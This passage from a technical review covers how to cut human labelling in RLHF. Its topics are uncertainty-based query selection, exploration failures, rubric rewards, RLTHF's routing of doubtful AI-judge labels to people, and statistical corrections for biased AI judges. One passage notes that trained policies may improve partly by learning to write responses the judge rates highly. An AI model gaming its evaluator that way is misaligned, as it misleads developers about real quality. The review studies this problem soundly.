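Without the nudge, the policy's performance improved for a while during online training, then collapsed. Adding the nudge worked better than going back to an earlier version of the policy or training more slowly. The algorithm also has a penalty similar to the KL penalty in standard RLHF, but it keeps the policy near a running average of its own recent versions, so the policy can gradually move far from the starting model.

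Asghari and colleagues also tried training the policy directly on the choices, with no reward model. This did somewhat better than offline RLHF, in which all the labels are for the starting model's responses, but was not competitive with the full online method.

### How much of the saving comes from query choice

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the algorithm matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. The win rate here is the average probability that the judge prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's, over 1,000 prompts that played no part in training. Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms:

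| Algorithm | What the judge compares | When the models update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two random responses from the starting model | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Two random responses from the latest policy | Every 25,600 labels, retraining from scratch |
| Online RLHF | Two random responses out of sixteen from the current policy | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | The pair out of sixteen with the highest variance | Every 64 labels |

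Almost the only difference between the last two rows is how the algorithm chooses the pair, so the gap between their win rates measures the value of choosing pairs that way. Information-directed exploration also has a larger main head, but a larger head did not help the other algorithms. The gap between offline and online RLHF measures the value of everything else, including fresh responses, frequent updates and the nudge.

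Asghari and colleagues say that online learning and query choice each bring "enormous gains", but they quantify only the combined gain. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, notes that periodic and plain online RLHF both help but do not match information-directed exploration. A developer who adds uncertainty-based selection to an otherwise offline pipeline should therefore expect much less than a tenfold saving. Periodic RLHF is a weak comparison for small budgets, because it first retrains after 25,600 labels, which is more than the best algorithm needed in total.

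Frequent updates are harder to arrange with real people. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds, and the models cannot be updated until each round's labels arrive. If a round took a day, the run would last most of a year.

Asghari and colleagues did not face this delay because they simulated human choices with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The reward model scored both responses, used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the scores into a probability of choosing each one, and drew a choice at random with those probabilities. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models and makes more complex choices.

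The simulator is still easier to learn from than a group of contractors. It has one fixed set of preferences, is unaffected by fatigue and follows exactly the formula that the trained reward model assumes. It also scored the finished models, so the tenfold saving measures how quickly a policy learns to score well with the simulator. The saving with human labels could be smaller.

### The 1,000-fold projection

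Asghari and colleagues also project that 1 million labels chosen by their algorithm would do as much as 1 billion labels in offline RLHF. They did not measure this 1,000-fold gain. They fitted a curve to each algorithm's results and extended both curves:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. The win rate is 50% when n equals a, and a larger b means that it approaches 100% faster. Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of offline labels, m, that match n well-chosen ones:

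m = a_offline · (n / a_efficient)^(b_efficient / b_offline)

The tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and the 1,000-fold gain at 1 million together imply that the exponent, b_efficient / b_offline, is about 2.2. If the exponent were 1.8, the gain at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold.

The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the projection extends the efficient algorithm's curve to at least five times as many labels as the experiment used, and the offline curve to 5,000 times as many. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%, but either might level off sooner. The measured tenfold gain is much better evidence than the projection.

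### How few labels selection could need

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) studies label complexity, the number of labels a method needs before it can reliably predict people's preferences. Previous guarantees for active preference learning covered only the worst case, but Zhao and Jun prove a guarantee that depends on how difficult the particular comparisons are.

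They start with a fixed collection of response pairs and aim to predict the preferred response in every one. Each pair has a true gap in reward, and the labels collected so far give an estimate of it with a margin of error. Their simpler method asks about the pair with the most remaining uncertainty:

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated gap|

A pair with an estimated gap of 3 ± 2 scores −1. The gap is almost certainly positive, so the winner is already clear. A pair with an estimated gap of 0.2 ± 0.5 scores 0.3 and still needs labels. A method that used only the margin of error would select the first pair for labelling because its margin is wider.

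Zhao and Jun's rule can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. One example has d unrelated pairs, one with a small gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. The number of labels needed to identify a pair's winner grows as 1/gap². A method that shrinks every margin evenly keeps labelling all the pairs until it has resolved the closest one, which takes about d/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's rule drops each pair once its winner is clear, so it needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

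For the general case they have a more complicated algorithm. The main term in its label complexity is:

ρ* = min over λ of max over pairs of ( V_λ(pair) / gap(pair)² )

Here λ is a division of the labels among the pairs, and V_λ is the resulting variance of a pair's estimated gap. The best division assigns the most labels to pairs with small gaps and to pairs whose labels also help to estimate those gaps. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound that applies to every reliable method. If no gap is larger than 3, ρ* is at most about 2.8 times the corresponding term in the lower bound, so this part of the guarantee cannot be improved much.

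The guarantee holds only if a linear score on fixed features explains people's preferences, apart from random noise. The algorithm must also repeat all its questions at the end, because its error margins hold only for labels chosen without regard to earlier answers. The simpler rule skips this step, but Zhao and Jun prove its advantage only for the example with unrelated pairs.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, choosing 50 pairs at a time because waiting for each label is rarely practical. Reward models trained on the pairs it chose predicted held-out preferences better than those trained using any of the five alternatives. A method that spread its queries widely without using the labels did well early but then stopped improving. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps started slowly and caught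 up. They trained only a small scoring layer in these tests, and they leave open how much a better reward model improves the policy.

Their goal also differs from a developer's. In the example with 100 pairs, about half of the 200 labels go to the one pair with a gap of 0.1. People would prefer the better response in that pair only 52% of the time, so a policy that learned the wrong order would lose very little.

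*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that a plausible way of exploring can waste an enormous number of labels. Many algorithms follow the principle of optimism, which favours options that might turn out to be very good. Suppose response A is worth 1, and B and C are both worth 0. While it is uncertain how B and C compare with A, an optimistic algorithm makes the policy favour both of them. If the algorithm then draws both responses for each comparison from this policy, the judge keeps comparing B with C, which gives no information about how either compares with A.

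Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy can stay stuck in this way for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. That is about 11,000 rounds when r_max/β is 10 and about 240 million when it is 20. Comparing every new response with one from a fixed reference model can also fail, because the new response almost always wins when the reference is poor. They propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, which removes the exponential dependence on r_max/β in a simplified setting with no prompts.

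*Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* finds the same exponential growth in all earlier algorithms for online RLHF, whether or not they explore actively. The growth matters most when preferences are lopsided, as with questions that have an objectively correct answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response that is 10 points worse wins once in about 22,000 comparisons. A hundred labels would usually look the same whether the gap was 6 points or 10. Most of these methods are also wasteful because they give the same bonus for exploring on every task. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead bases the bonus on the data already collected.

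Asghari and colleagues' variance rule measures uncertainty about the comparison itself, so it would stop selecting B and C once the heads agreed about them. But it can select only from the sixteen responses it is given. If the policy has almost stopped writing responses like A, people will not be asked to judge them.

### When a model's confidence misleads selection

All these rules depend on the reward model's estimate of its own uncertainty. If all 100 heads give a probability of 0.95 to a response that people would reject, the variance is zero and the algorithm will choose any pair on which the heads disagree instead. The error stays in the reward model, and the policy trains towards it. The heads can share such an error because they are trained on the same labels. They also use the same underlying language model, so if its internal representation misses a difference between two responses,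 no head can detect it. Asghari and colleagues suggest modelling uncertainty deeper inside the reward model.

Mathematics problems offer a clear test because researchers can check which of a model's confident answers are wrong. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) study training in which a program checks each final answer against a correct answer that somebody has to supply. Developers can avoid that work by letting the model attempt a problem several times and treating its most common answer as correct. When Wang and colleagues did this for every problem, performance improved at first and then collapsed. The provisional answers had been getting less accurate before the collapse, and removing the wrong ones kept training stable.

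They then supplied the correct answer for 20% of the problems and kept provisional answers for the rest, a task they call active label acquisition. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model:

| Correct answers supplied | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by how scattered the model's answers are | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
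| 20%, chosen by the probability of the model's responses | 22.2% | 32.7% | 36.2% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE, Wang and colleagues' method | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Choosing by the model's uncertainty was little better than choosing at random, and neither method consistently beat supplying no answers. Wang and colleagues explain this by measuring how much a correct answer would change the training signal. They calculate each attempt's advantage, scaled by the standard deviation of the rewards, once with the provisional answer and once with the correct one, and call the distance between the two lists of advantages the corrective advantage gap.

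Suppose that seven of eight attempts give the wrong answer, 12, and one gives the right answer, 15. Using 12 as the provisional answer rewards the seven wrong attempts and penalises the right one, so the gap is 5.66, the largest possible for eight attempts. Now suppose that all eight attempts give different answers, one of them right, and the provisional answer is one of the wrong ones. Correcting it changes which attempt earns the reward, and the gap is 4.28. A rule that prioritises scattered answers would pick the second case first, although the error in the first does more damage.

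Calculating this gap requires the correct answer, so CARE predicts it with two small classifiers that learn from the answers already supplied. One estimates whether the most common answer is right. Where it is probably wrong, the other estimates the size of the gap. CARE then requests correct answers for the problems with the largest predicted gaps and discards the remaining doubtful problems. On the smallest model, CARE matched full labelling with 40% of the answers.

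Much of CARE's advantage seems to come from discarding bad provisional answers. It outperformed a selection method that knew the true gaps but kept all the other provisional answers. The simpler selection rules also did better when training used only the problems with supplied answers.

In *Learn More with Less*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that selecting problems by the model's uncertainty worked better during training than before it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 30% of a set of mathematics problems. When they selected the most uncertain problems before training, accuracy was 70.3% or 71.0%, depending on the measure of uncertainty, against 70.8% for random selection. When they selected within each batch during training, using the current model's uncertainty, accuracy was about 72%, against 68.2% for random selection and 73.2% for the full set. Their own selection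 score reached 72.9%, but it depends on whether each attempt is correct, so it requires the answers before the problems can be selected. It therefore saves computing rather than labels.

These experiments involve correct answers rather than preferences, but selection can also fail to help on fuzzy tasks. Ye and Benton found that selection did not help when they updated proxies from expert feedback. The same risk applies when developers choose which of an AI judge's labels people should check, since a biased judge may assign high confidence to wrong labels.

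A simple precaution is to choose some pairs at random. If a developer sets aside 1,000 of 20,000 labels for random pairs, and the heads agree on the wrong winner in 3% of pairs, people will see about 30 of those errors. A random sample also gives a less biased estimate of the reward model's accuracy, because pairs chosen for disagreement are harder than average. Single labels are noisy, so a developer would need a second opinion on the surprising ones to tell real errors from chance.

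## Dividing the labelling between people and AI judges

When people label only carefully chosen pairs, most pairs are left without a label. Developers can use an AI judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs, to label the rest. People write the criteria the judge applies and correct its mistakes.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. People wrote a short list of principles, and a language model used them to decide which of two responses was less harmful. Lee and colleagues at Google later tested AI labels on other tasks, including summarisation, under the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A reward model learns the biases of its labellers, whether they are AI judges or human contractors.

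### Written criteria as a reward

A general principle such as "be accurate" does not tell a judge what an accurate answer to a particular question contains. Developers now often use rubrics, which are checklists, usually written for a single prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) turn a rubric directly into a reward, with no preference labels:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

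Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge decides that the response meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9.

One of their prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but doctors start with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria with a total weight of 5.3. A response that applies the formula, uses the patient's data and interprets the test result, but recommends all 780 units, scores 2.0 out of 5.3, or 0.38. A response that misses only the optional criterion scores 0.94. The policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average, so the dangerous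 answer becomes less likely despite its partial credit.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better overall. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others:

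| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Expert knowledge helped whether it came as grading criteria or as a good answer from which a model could derive the criteria. HealthBench has about ten criteria per conversation, so writing one answer may be quicker than writing the criteria. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

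GPT-4o mini judged responses in both training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from models learning to write responses that it rates highly. On a multiple-choice science test, which avoids this problem, models trained with rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on plain ratings.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics have spread since then. One project used checkable answers for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions, and combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone. In mathematics, rubrics can penalise a faulty step that happens to lead to the right answer. QuRL, a method for open-ended questions, collects the criteria for each question from the web. Other methods rewrite rubrics during training, because nobody can list in advance every fault that a policy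 will develop.

### Sending the doubtful labels to people

A judge with good criteria still makes mistakes. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to find them without having people check every label. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and most of the team worked at Microsoft. The algorithm runs in rounds:

1. GPT-4o reads a description of the task and the user's criteria, then picks the better response in every pair.
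2. A reward model trains on these labels.
3. The reward model scores both responses in each pair. The margin is the score of the response that GPT-4o chose minus the score of the one it rejected. The algorithm ranks all the pairs by margin.
4. Plotted in order, the margins fall steeply, level off and fall steeply again. The first bend is the "elbow" and the second the "knee". Labels to the left of the elbow are probably right. If the elbow is at a margin of +2, the algorithm flips every label with a margin below −2 without asking anyone.
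5. People label pairs from −2 upwards until they have done 4% of the pairs.
6. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on AI labels well to the left of the knee. The algorithm leaves out the doubtful labels in between, and leaves out fewer of them in later rounds.
7. The new reward model scores all the pairs again, and the cycle returns to step 3.

A reward model learns patterns that many pairs share, so if one label goes against those patterns, the model may still score the response that label rejected higher, even though it was trained on the label.

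Suppose a Reddit user asks whether to lend money to a brother who never repaid an earlier loan. Summary A reads well but omits the earlier loan, while summary B is clumsy but complete. GPT-4o wrongly labels A as better. The first reward model scores A at 1.1 and B at 1.6, so the margin for GPT-4o's choice is −0.5. People start labelling at a margin of −2 and work up to −0.8, where the round's budget runs out. Nobody sees this pair, and the algorithm leaves it out of the next training set.

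However, people have corrected other labels that favoured fluent summaries with missing facts. The second reward model therefore scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.9. The margin is now −1.5, so the model gives GPT-4o's choice a probability of 18%. This time the pair goes to a person, who chooses B, and four copies of the corrected pair enter the next training set. If the margin had fallen below −2, the algorithm would have flipped the label automatically.

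### What the RLTHF results measure

Xu and colleagues tested the algorithm on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 161,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and on 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, known as TL;DR. They ran it on a random quarter of each dataset and had the final reward model label the whole dataset. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy directly on the labels. The win rates below are against the same policy before this training, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge:

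| Labels used to train the policy | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF used human labels for about 9,700 pairs in HH-RLHF (6%) and about 6,500 in TL;DR (7%). These pairs all came from one quarter of the data, where people labelled roughly one pair in four. On test pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR.

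How the researchers used the human labels mattered as much as the choice of pairs. In a five-round test that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, accuracy on HH-RLHF reached 87.7% when they repeated human labels and left out doubtful AI labels. Without those two steps, it stayed near 76%, even though people supplied just as many corrections. It also ended near 76% with no human labels at all.

The "human" labels in these experiments were already stored in the datasets, and no new ones were collected from people. Because the stored labels contain many mistakes, Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all of them and flipped every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth in every experiment.

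Flipping the labels probably removed more mistakes than it added. A policy trained on the altered HH-RLHF labels had a win rate of 55.7%, compared with 51.0% for one trained on the originals. But every altered label set now matches the verdicts of one reward model, so the experiments show that 6 or 7% of that model's verdicts are enough to recover most of the others. Real annotators would be less consistent, which would make their labels harder for another reward model to learn. Producing the altered labels also required all of the original human labels. The result is good evidence for the method of finding disagreements, but much weaker evidence that a developer starting with no labels could save 93% of the labelling.

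### Learning which pairs need a person

RLTHF assumes that a pair needs a person when the reward model disagrees with the judge. *Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues, instead learns from data which pairs need a person. They collect a human and an AI label for each pair, and train reward models on many mixtures of the two. A second model learns to predict from the features of the pairs how well each mixture will work. For a new dataset, it picks the pairs to send to people before anyone has labelled them. It can therefore learn that people are needed on some topic even where the AI judge is confident. The method needs an initial dataset that people have labelled in full, and what the model learns may not carry over to a different judge or task.

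### Curating millions of pairs from a human-verified seed

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathering 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Language models had produced most of the responses and labels, and the team used a small amount of human work to decide which labels to trust.

Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the researchers, checked 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs in total. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 each, the labels cost about $8,000 to $80,000 in total.

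In the first stage, which had eight rounds, the researchers used a reward model to predict the human-verified labels. For each pair that it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. For pairs that it got right, they retrieved fewer when the model was more confident. They retrieved four if it gave the right answer a probability of 0.6, but only one if the probability was 0.9. A group of AI judges then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt.

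RLTHF would miss a wrong AI label if the reward model's prediction matched it with high confidence. Liu and colleagues' search can find such an error because it starts from cases where the model's prediction differs from a person's judgement, but only if the human-verified set contains an error of the same kind.

The second stage needed no new human labels. The researchers trained another reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. They kept a public label only if this model agreed with it and so did either the AI judges or the best reward model from the first stage. The finished training set had 26 million pairs, and the number of pairs people had checked was less than half a percent of that.

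An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on this set averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Training against the new model also produced better policies, which high benchmark scores do not guarantee. A Llama policy trained against it averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for a policy trained against the better of two earlier reward models.

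Human labels were essential to these gains. In tests on an early version of the data with 16 million pairs, the reward model scored 83.0% after eight rounds with human guidance, but about 74% when AI judges and a reward model filtered the same data without it. In a separate single-round test, filtering by people raised the score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by AI judges.

### Errors that look confident

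These methods save labour by not asking people to check labels given with high confidence. RLTHF accepts a label if its margin is high, and Liu and colleagues' second stage accepts one if several models agree on it. Both assume that a wrong label will usually have a low margin or lead to disagreement between models.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides some support for this. Li, Miao and colleagues study Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Only 12 to 21% of its errors on preference pairs had a confidence of 0.9 or more. They accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the other 31% of pairs to GPT-6, a far more expensive judge. On 1,610 held-out pairs, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost.

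Jev's confidence was a weaker guide to its errors when the worse answer was more elaborately written. Given a random right verdict and a random wrong one, Jev was less confident in the wrong one 84% of the time when the answers being compared matched in style, but only 76% of the time when the worse answer was more elaborate. On two new sets of questions about correctness, where Jev was much weaker than GPT-6, it had to pass 74% of pairs to GPT-6 for the combination to match GPT-6's accuracy. A developer who sends doubtful labels to people should expect the same pattern, with the smallest savings in labour on the tasks where the judge is weakest.

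The errors that remain confident are a harder problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human ratings, covering essays, dialogue and answers to questions, and gave these 84 cases to three AI judges from other companies. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies did so almost as often. A second AI judge is therefore little use for finding these errors, and adding more may not help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that correlated errors reduce nine judges to the equivalent of two independent ones.

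Some of these cases may not be errors by the judges. Among outputs that several people had rated, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. The raters may also have followed conventions that were missing from the judges' criteria. On one set of learners' essays, people gave one of the top two grades in 36% of cases, while Jev and the three other judges did so in no more than about 4%. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest testing this by giving judges an example essay for each grade. If the examples help, better criteria would fix many errors that escalation would not find.

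RLTHF is especially vulnerable to consistent errors, because its reward model learns from the AI judge's own labels. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs of summaries, one contains an invented detail that makes it more vivid, and the judge picks that one every time. The reward model learns to score the vivid summaries higher, so all 1,000 wrong labels get high margins and people see none of them.

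If the judge makes the mistake in only 800 of the 1,000 pairs, the reward model may still learn the majority pattern. The 200 correct labels then have the low margins. The algorithm may flip those with the lowest margins, which makes the data worse. People will confirm any correct labels they see, and since each human label counts four times, 200 confirmations would carry as much weight as the 800 errors. People therefore have a chance to find an inconsistent bias. Xu and colleagues' experiments cannot show how often people would miss a consistent one, because a reward model supplied the ground truth. If that model had the same bias, the wrong labels would count as correct.

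AI judges' mistakes also tend to go in one direction. In 14 of 20 set-ups in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judge's errors came from accepting wrong answers. Collecting more labels from such a judge does not average these errors out. A small human-labelled sample can correct the average bias statistically, but it has to include cases where the judge is confident.

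### Spot checks of confident labels

As with active querying, people can check some confident labels at random. RLTHF includes a small check of this kind before the first round, in which people review fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, taken from those with the highest margins. If they often disagree with the AI judge, the developer rewrites the criteria, though Xu and colleagues never needed to.

For a quarter of HH-RLHF, 0.1% is about 40 pairs. That is enough to reveal a judge that gets the whole task wrong, but not enough to reveal a narrower fault. Even if all 40 labels are right, the true error rate could be as high as 7%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 labels with no mistakes. Checking 300 labels would add only 3% to the 9,700 human labels that RLTHF used on HH-RLHF.

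Liu and colleagues ran a check like this on their automatic second stage. People agreed with 86% of a random sample of the labels that the two reward models had kept, and with 92% of a sample of those the models had flipped. With two older reward models, not trained on the new human labels, the figures were only 71% and 60%. Human guidance made the models' agreement more trustworthy, but people still rejected about one in seven of the kept labels. If that rate held across all 26 million pairs, people would reject about 3.6 million labels, though some of these would be matters of taste on which people also disagree.

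People who check labels in a hurry can miss the same things as the AI judge. When Liu and colleagues' annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their work raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. When they also had written guidelines for each pair, a search engine for checking facts and AI tools for running code, their work raised it by 3.2 points.

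## Correcting a biased judge with a small human-labelled sample

A developer who suspects an AI judge is biased can estimate the size of its error instead of changing its labels. People score a small random sample of the outputs the judge has scored, and the average difference between their scores and the judge's serves as the correction. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) traces the idea to survey sampling in the 1970s. Machine learning researchers have called it prediction-powered inference since 2023.

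### The prediction-powered estimator

Suppose the developer wants to know what share of a model's outputs is acceptable. The judge scores a large set of N outputs, and both the judge and people score a separate random set of n. The estimate is:

estimate = mean AI score on the N outputs + mean of (human score − AI score) on the n outputs

Suppose the judge accepts 78% of 10,000 outputs. On another 200, it accepts 160 and people accept 144, so its acceptance rate is 8 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 78 − 8 = 70%. The 200 human labels alone would give 72%, but the judge accepted 80% of that sample and only 78% of the large set, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average by chance.

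The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. The judge's quality affects its variance:

variance = Var(AI score)/N + Var(human score − AI score)/n

The first term is close to zero when there are many AI scores, and the second is small when the human and AI scores rise and fall together. If the 200 outputs include 20 that only the judge accepted and 4 that only people accepted, the standard error is 2.4 points, compared with 3.2 for the human labels alone. Without the judge, people would have to label about 345 outputs to get the same precision.

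A weak judge can make the estimate worse than ignoring it. If the two kinds of score vary equally, this happens whenever their correlation is below 0.5. The remedy is to give the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = mean human score on the n outputs + λ · (mean AI score on the N outputs − mean AI score on the n outputs)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value is Cov(human, AI) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(AI)). At this value, using the judge never increases the variance.

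### The limit on savings

With the best weight, the variance is that of the human labels alone multiplied by 1 − r²/(1 + n/N), where r is the correlation between human and AI scores. As the number of AI scores grows without limit, each human label becomes worth 1/(1 − r²) labels:

| Correlation between human and AI scores | Value of one human label |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
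| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 |

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that for yes-or-no scores and a random human sample, no unbiased method can do better unless it models how the scores depend on the prompt. In the example with 200 human labels, r is 0.69 and the limit is 1.9. Increasing the number of AI scores from 10,000 to a million would raise the developer's figure from 1.88 to 1.91.

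The judge in that example agrees with people on 88% of outputs but saves less than half of the human labels. Agreement is a poor guide to the saving. For example, if 90 of a model's 100 outputs are good, two judges can each agree with people on 90 of the 100 and save different amounts. If a judge rejects all ten bad outputs and ten good ones, r is 0.67 and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If it misses five bad outputs and rejects five good ones, r is 0.44 and each label is worth only about 1.2. A judge that accepts every output also agrees with people on 90 of the 100, but it saves no labels.

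### The factor-of-two bound

Developers most want help evaluating new models, which may well be better than the judge, but Dorner and colleagues show that the savings are smallest in this case. If the judge's agreement with the ground truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score, r² cannot exceed one half, so using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The judge that rejected ten good outputs along with the ten bad ones comes close to this limit. Half of its rejections are false alarms, and collecting more of its scores would not reveal which ones.

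In practice the savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues used one model's answers in place of the answer key. This less than doubled the value of each human label even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, and more than doubled it only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced experts who compare chatbot answers, the value nearly doubled for some models but never fully did. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the bound depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so stronger judges do not raise it if the evaluated models improve as fast.

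The bound does not always apply, because it assumes that judging is about as hard as the task itself, and judging is often much easier. For judges that give probabilities, the limit on the prediction-powered estimator is 2/ε if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, so a judge with a quarter of the mistakes could make each human label worth up to eight labels used without a judge. Stratified sampling, which divides the outputs into groups and samples each one, can help somewhat, and rare failures need deliberate sampling in any case. The same limit applies to cheap human labellers. If their majority vote is less accurate than the model, their labels are worth little compared with an expert's.

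A developer can also estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, but this may help little when the human sample is small. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses these error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety threshold. Suppose the threshold is 25%, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 10% of good outputs. A model exactly at the threshold would have 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30% of its outputs flagged. With 10,000 AI labels and exact knowledge of the error rates, the paper's formula would pass a model with an estimated failure rate of up to about 24%, at a 5% risk of passing an unsafe one. If the developer estimates the error rates from 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, the limit drops to about 19%. Nearly all the uncertainty in this corrected estimate comes from the human sample, and a test on the 100 human labels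 alone would have a limit of about 18%. Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered methods had more statistical power than their own, although every practical method fell well short of the test with known error rates.

Accepting a little bias in the estimate can help when there are very few human labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but confine the error rates to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% when they estimated separate rates for outputs on which the judge was more and less confident. Achieving a 30% reduction by adding labels alone would take roughly 1.4 times as many.

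### What carries over to training

Evaluation measures the model's average score, while training depends on which outputs are better than others. If a judge scores every output 8 points too high, the evaluation is off by 8 points, but training is unchanged because every output's advantage stays the same. A judge that overrates long answers and underrates short ones may have an average error of zero and still train the policy to write needlessly long answers. For training, the correction must therefore apply to the gradient, the direction in which a label moves the model's weights.

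The formula for the savings carries over almost unchanged. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that the variance of an unbiased prediction-powered gradient cannot fall below:

S/n = σ² · (1 − r²)/n

Here n is the number of human labels in a training batch, σ² is the variance of the gradient from a single human label, and r is now the correlation between the gradients that human and AI labels give for the same pair. Early in training, when the model gives roughly even odds on every pair, r is about 2A − 1, where A is the judge's rate of agreement with people. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are no more common on pairs with large gradients. If the judge agreed with people 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors did with one another, r would be 0.46 and each human label would be worth about 1.3 labels used without the judge. For each to be worth five, the judge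 would need 95% agreement.

The requirement that the method be unbiased matters less in training, since a slightly wrong gradient can still improve the policy. RLTHF, which flips or discards AI labels that a reward model finds doubtful, does not meet this requirement, so its much larger reported savings do not contradict the bound. Frankel and colleagues make the compromise explicit by applying only a share, a, of the human correction. With unlimited AI labels, the best share is:

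a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the judge's bias in the gradient. If B² equals S/n, the method applies half the correction, and the mean squared error of the gradient is half that of the best unbiased method. If B² is a tenth of S/n, it applies 9% of the correction and the error falls by 91%. With a very biased judge it returns to the unbiased method. ABC-Align adjusts the share during training and outperformed earlier methods of this kind on models of up to 3 billion parameters. It has to estimate the judge's bias from the same few human labels, though, so it is least certain of B when labels are scarcest.

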